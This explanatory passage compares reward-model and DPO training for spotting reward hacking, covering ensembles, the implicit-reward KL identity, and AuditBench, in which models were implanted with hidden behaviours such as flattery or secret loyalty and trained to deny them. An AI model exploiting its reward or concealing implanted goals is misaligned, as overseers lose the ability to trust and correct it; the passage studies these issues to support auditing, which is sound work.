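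Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Lin and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on such ensembles. Coste and co-authors found that ensembles help limit over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and co-authors found that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

A developer could also train several DPO models and compare their log-ratios. Each model is a full policy, so this takes a lot of compute if the policy is large. More importantly, the developer can see where the models disagree only after each policy has been trained on its own reward. A two-stage method can lower the reward of answers on which its reward models disagree while the policy is learning. To do the same with DPO models, the developer would have to use their combined scores in another round of training.

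In both kinds of ensemble, disagreement reveals only errors that the members don't share. If all the members start from Gemma, for example, they may all rate "love" too highly.

### Watching for reward hacking

In a two-stage method, developers can plot the reward model's score for the policy's answers next to an independent measure of quality. If the score keeps rising while quality falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model, and the highest-scoring answers often show how.

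The implicit reward can't play the same role for its own policy. Averaged over the answers that the policy writes, it is

E[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average implicit reward that a DPO policy assigns to its own answers is the policy's distance from its reference, multiplied by β. It rises whether the policy becomes more accurate or more flattering. A developer could score the answers with a frozen earlier DPO model instead, but that model then serves as a separate reward model.

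Both methods can over-optimise, so both need an independent judge. But the one-stage method has no separate score whose rise would help explain what went wrong.

### Auditing the policy itself

Without a reward model, auditors have to study the policy's behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measure how difficult this can be. They implanted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

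With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best tool that uses only its outputs. Models trained with KTO, which learns from good and bad examples much as DPO does, confessed less often than those trained only on good examples.

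A reward model can score any answer directly, so an auditor doesn't have to elicit a behaviour first. *AuditBench* probably overstates how much harder auditing is without a reward model, because the researchers deliberately trained their models to conceal something and none of the 13 tool configurations compared a model's probabilities with those of the original model. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the log-ratio methods that could partly replace an audit of a reward model.

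The policy still needs auditing under a two-stage method. A reward model shows what training encourages, but the policy may learn something else or keep unwanted behavior from its reference policy. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise where teams had to find 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some failed even after tens of hours of work.

This gives some support to the argument that fewer stages leave fewer places for error. Hejna and Sadigh make this argument about training, but it also applies to auditing, because a one-stage method has no separate reward model to check for inherited biases. But developers also lose the chance to find a bad objective before a policy has learned it.
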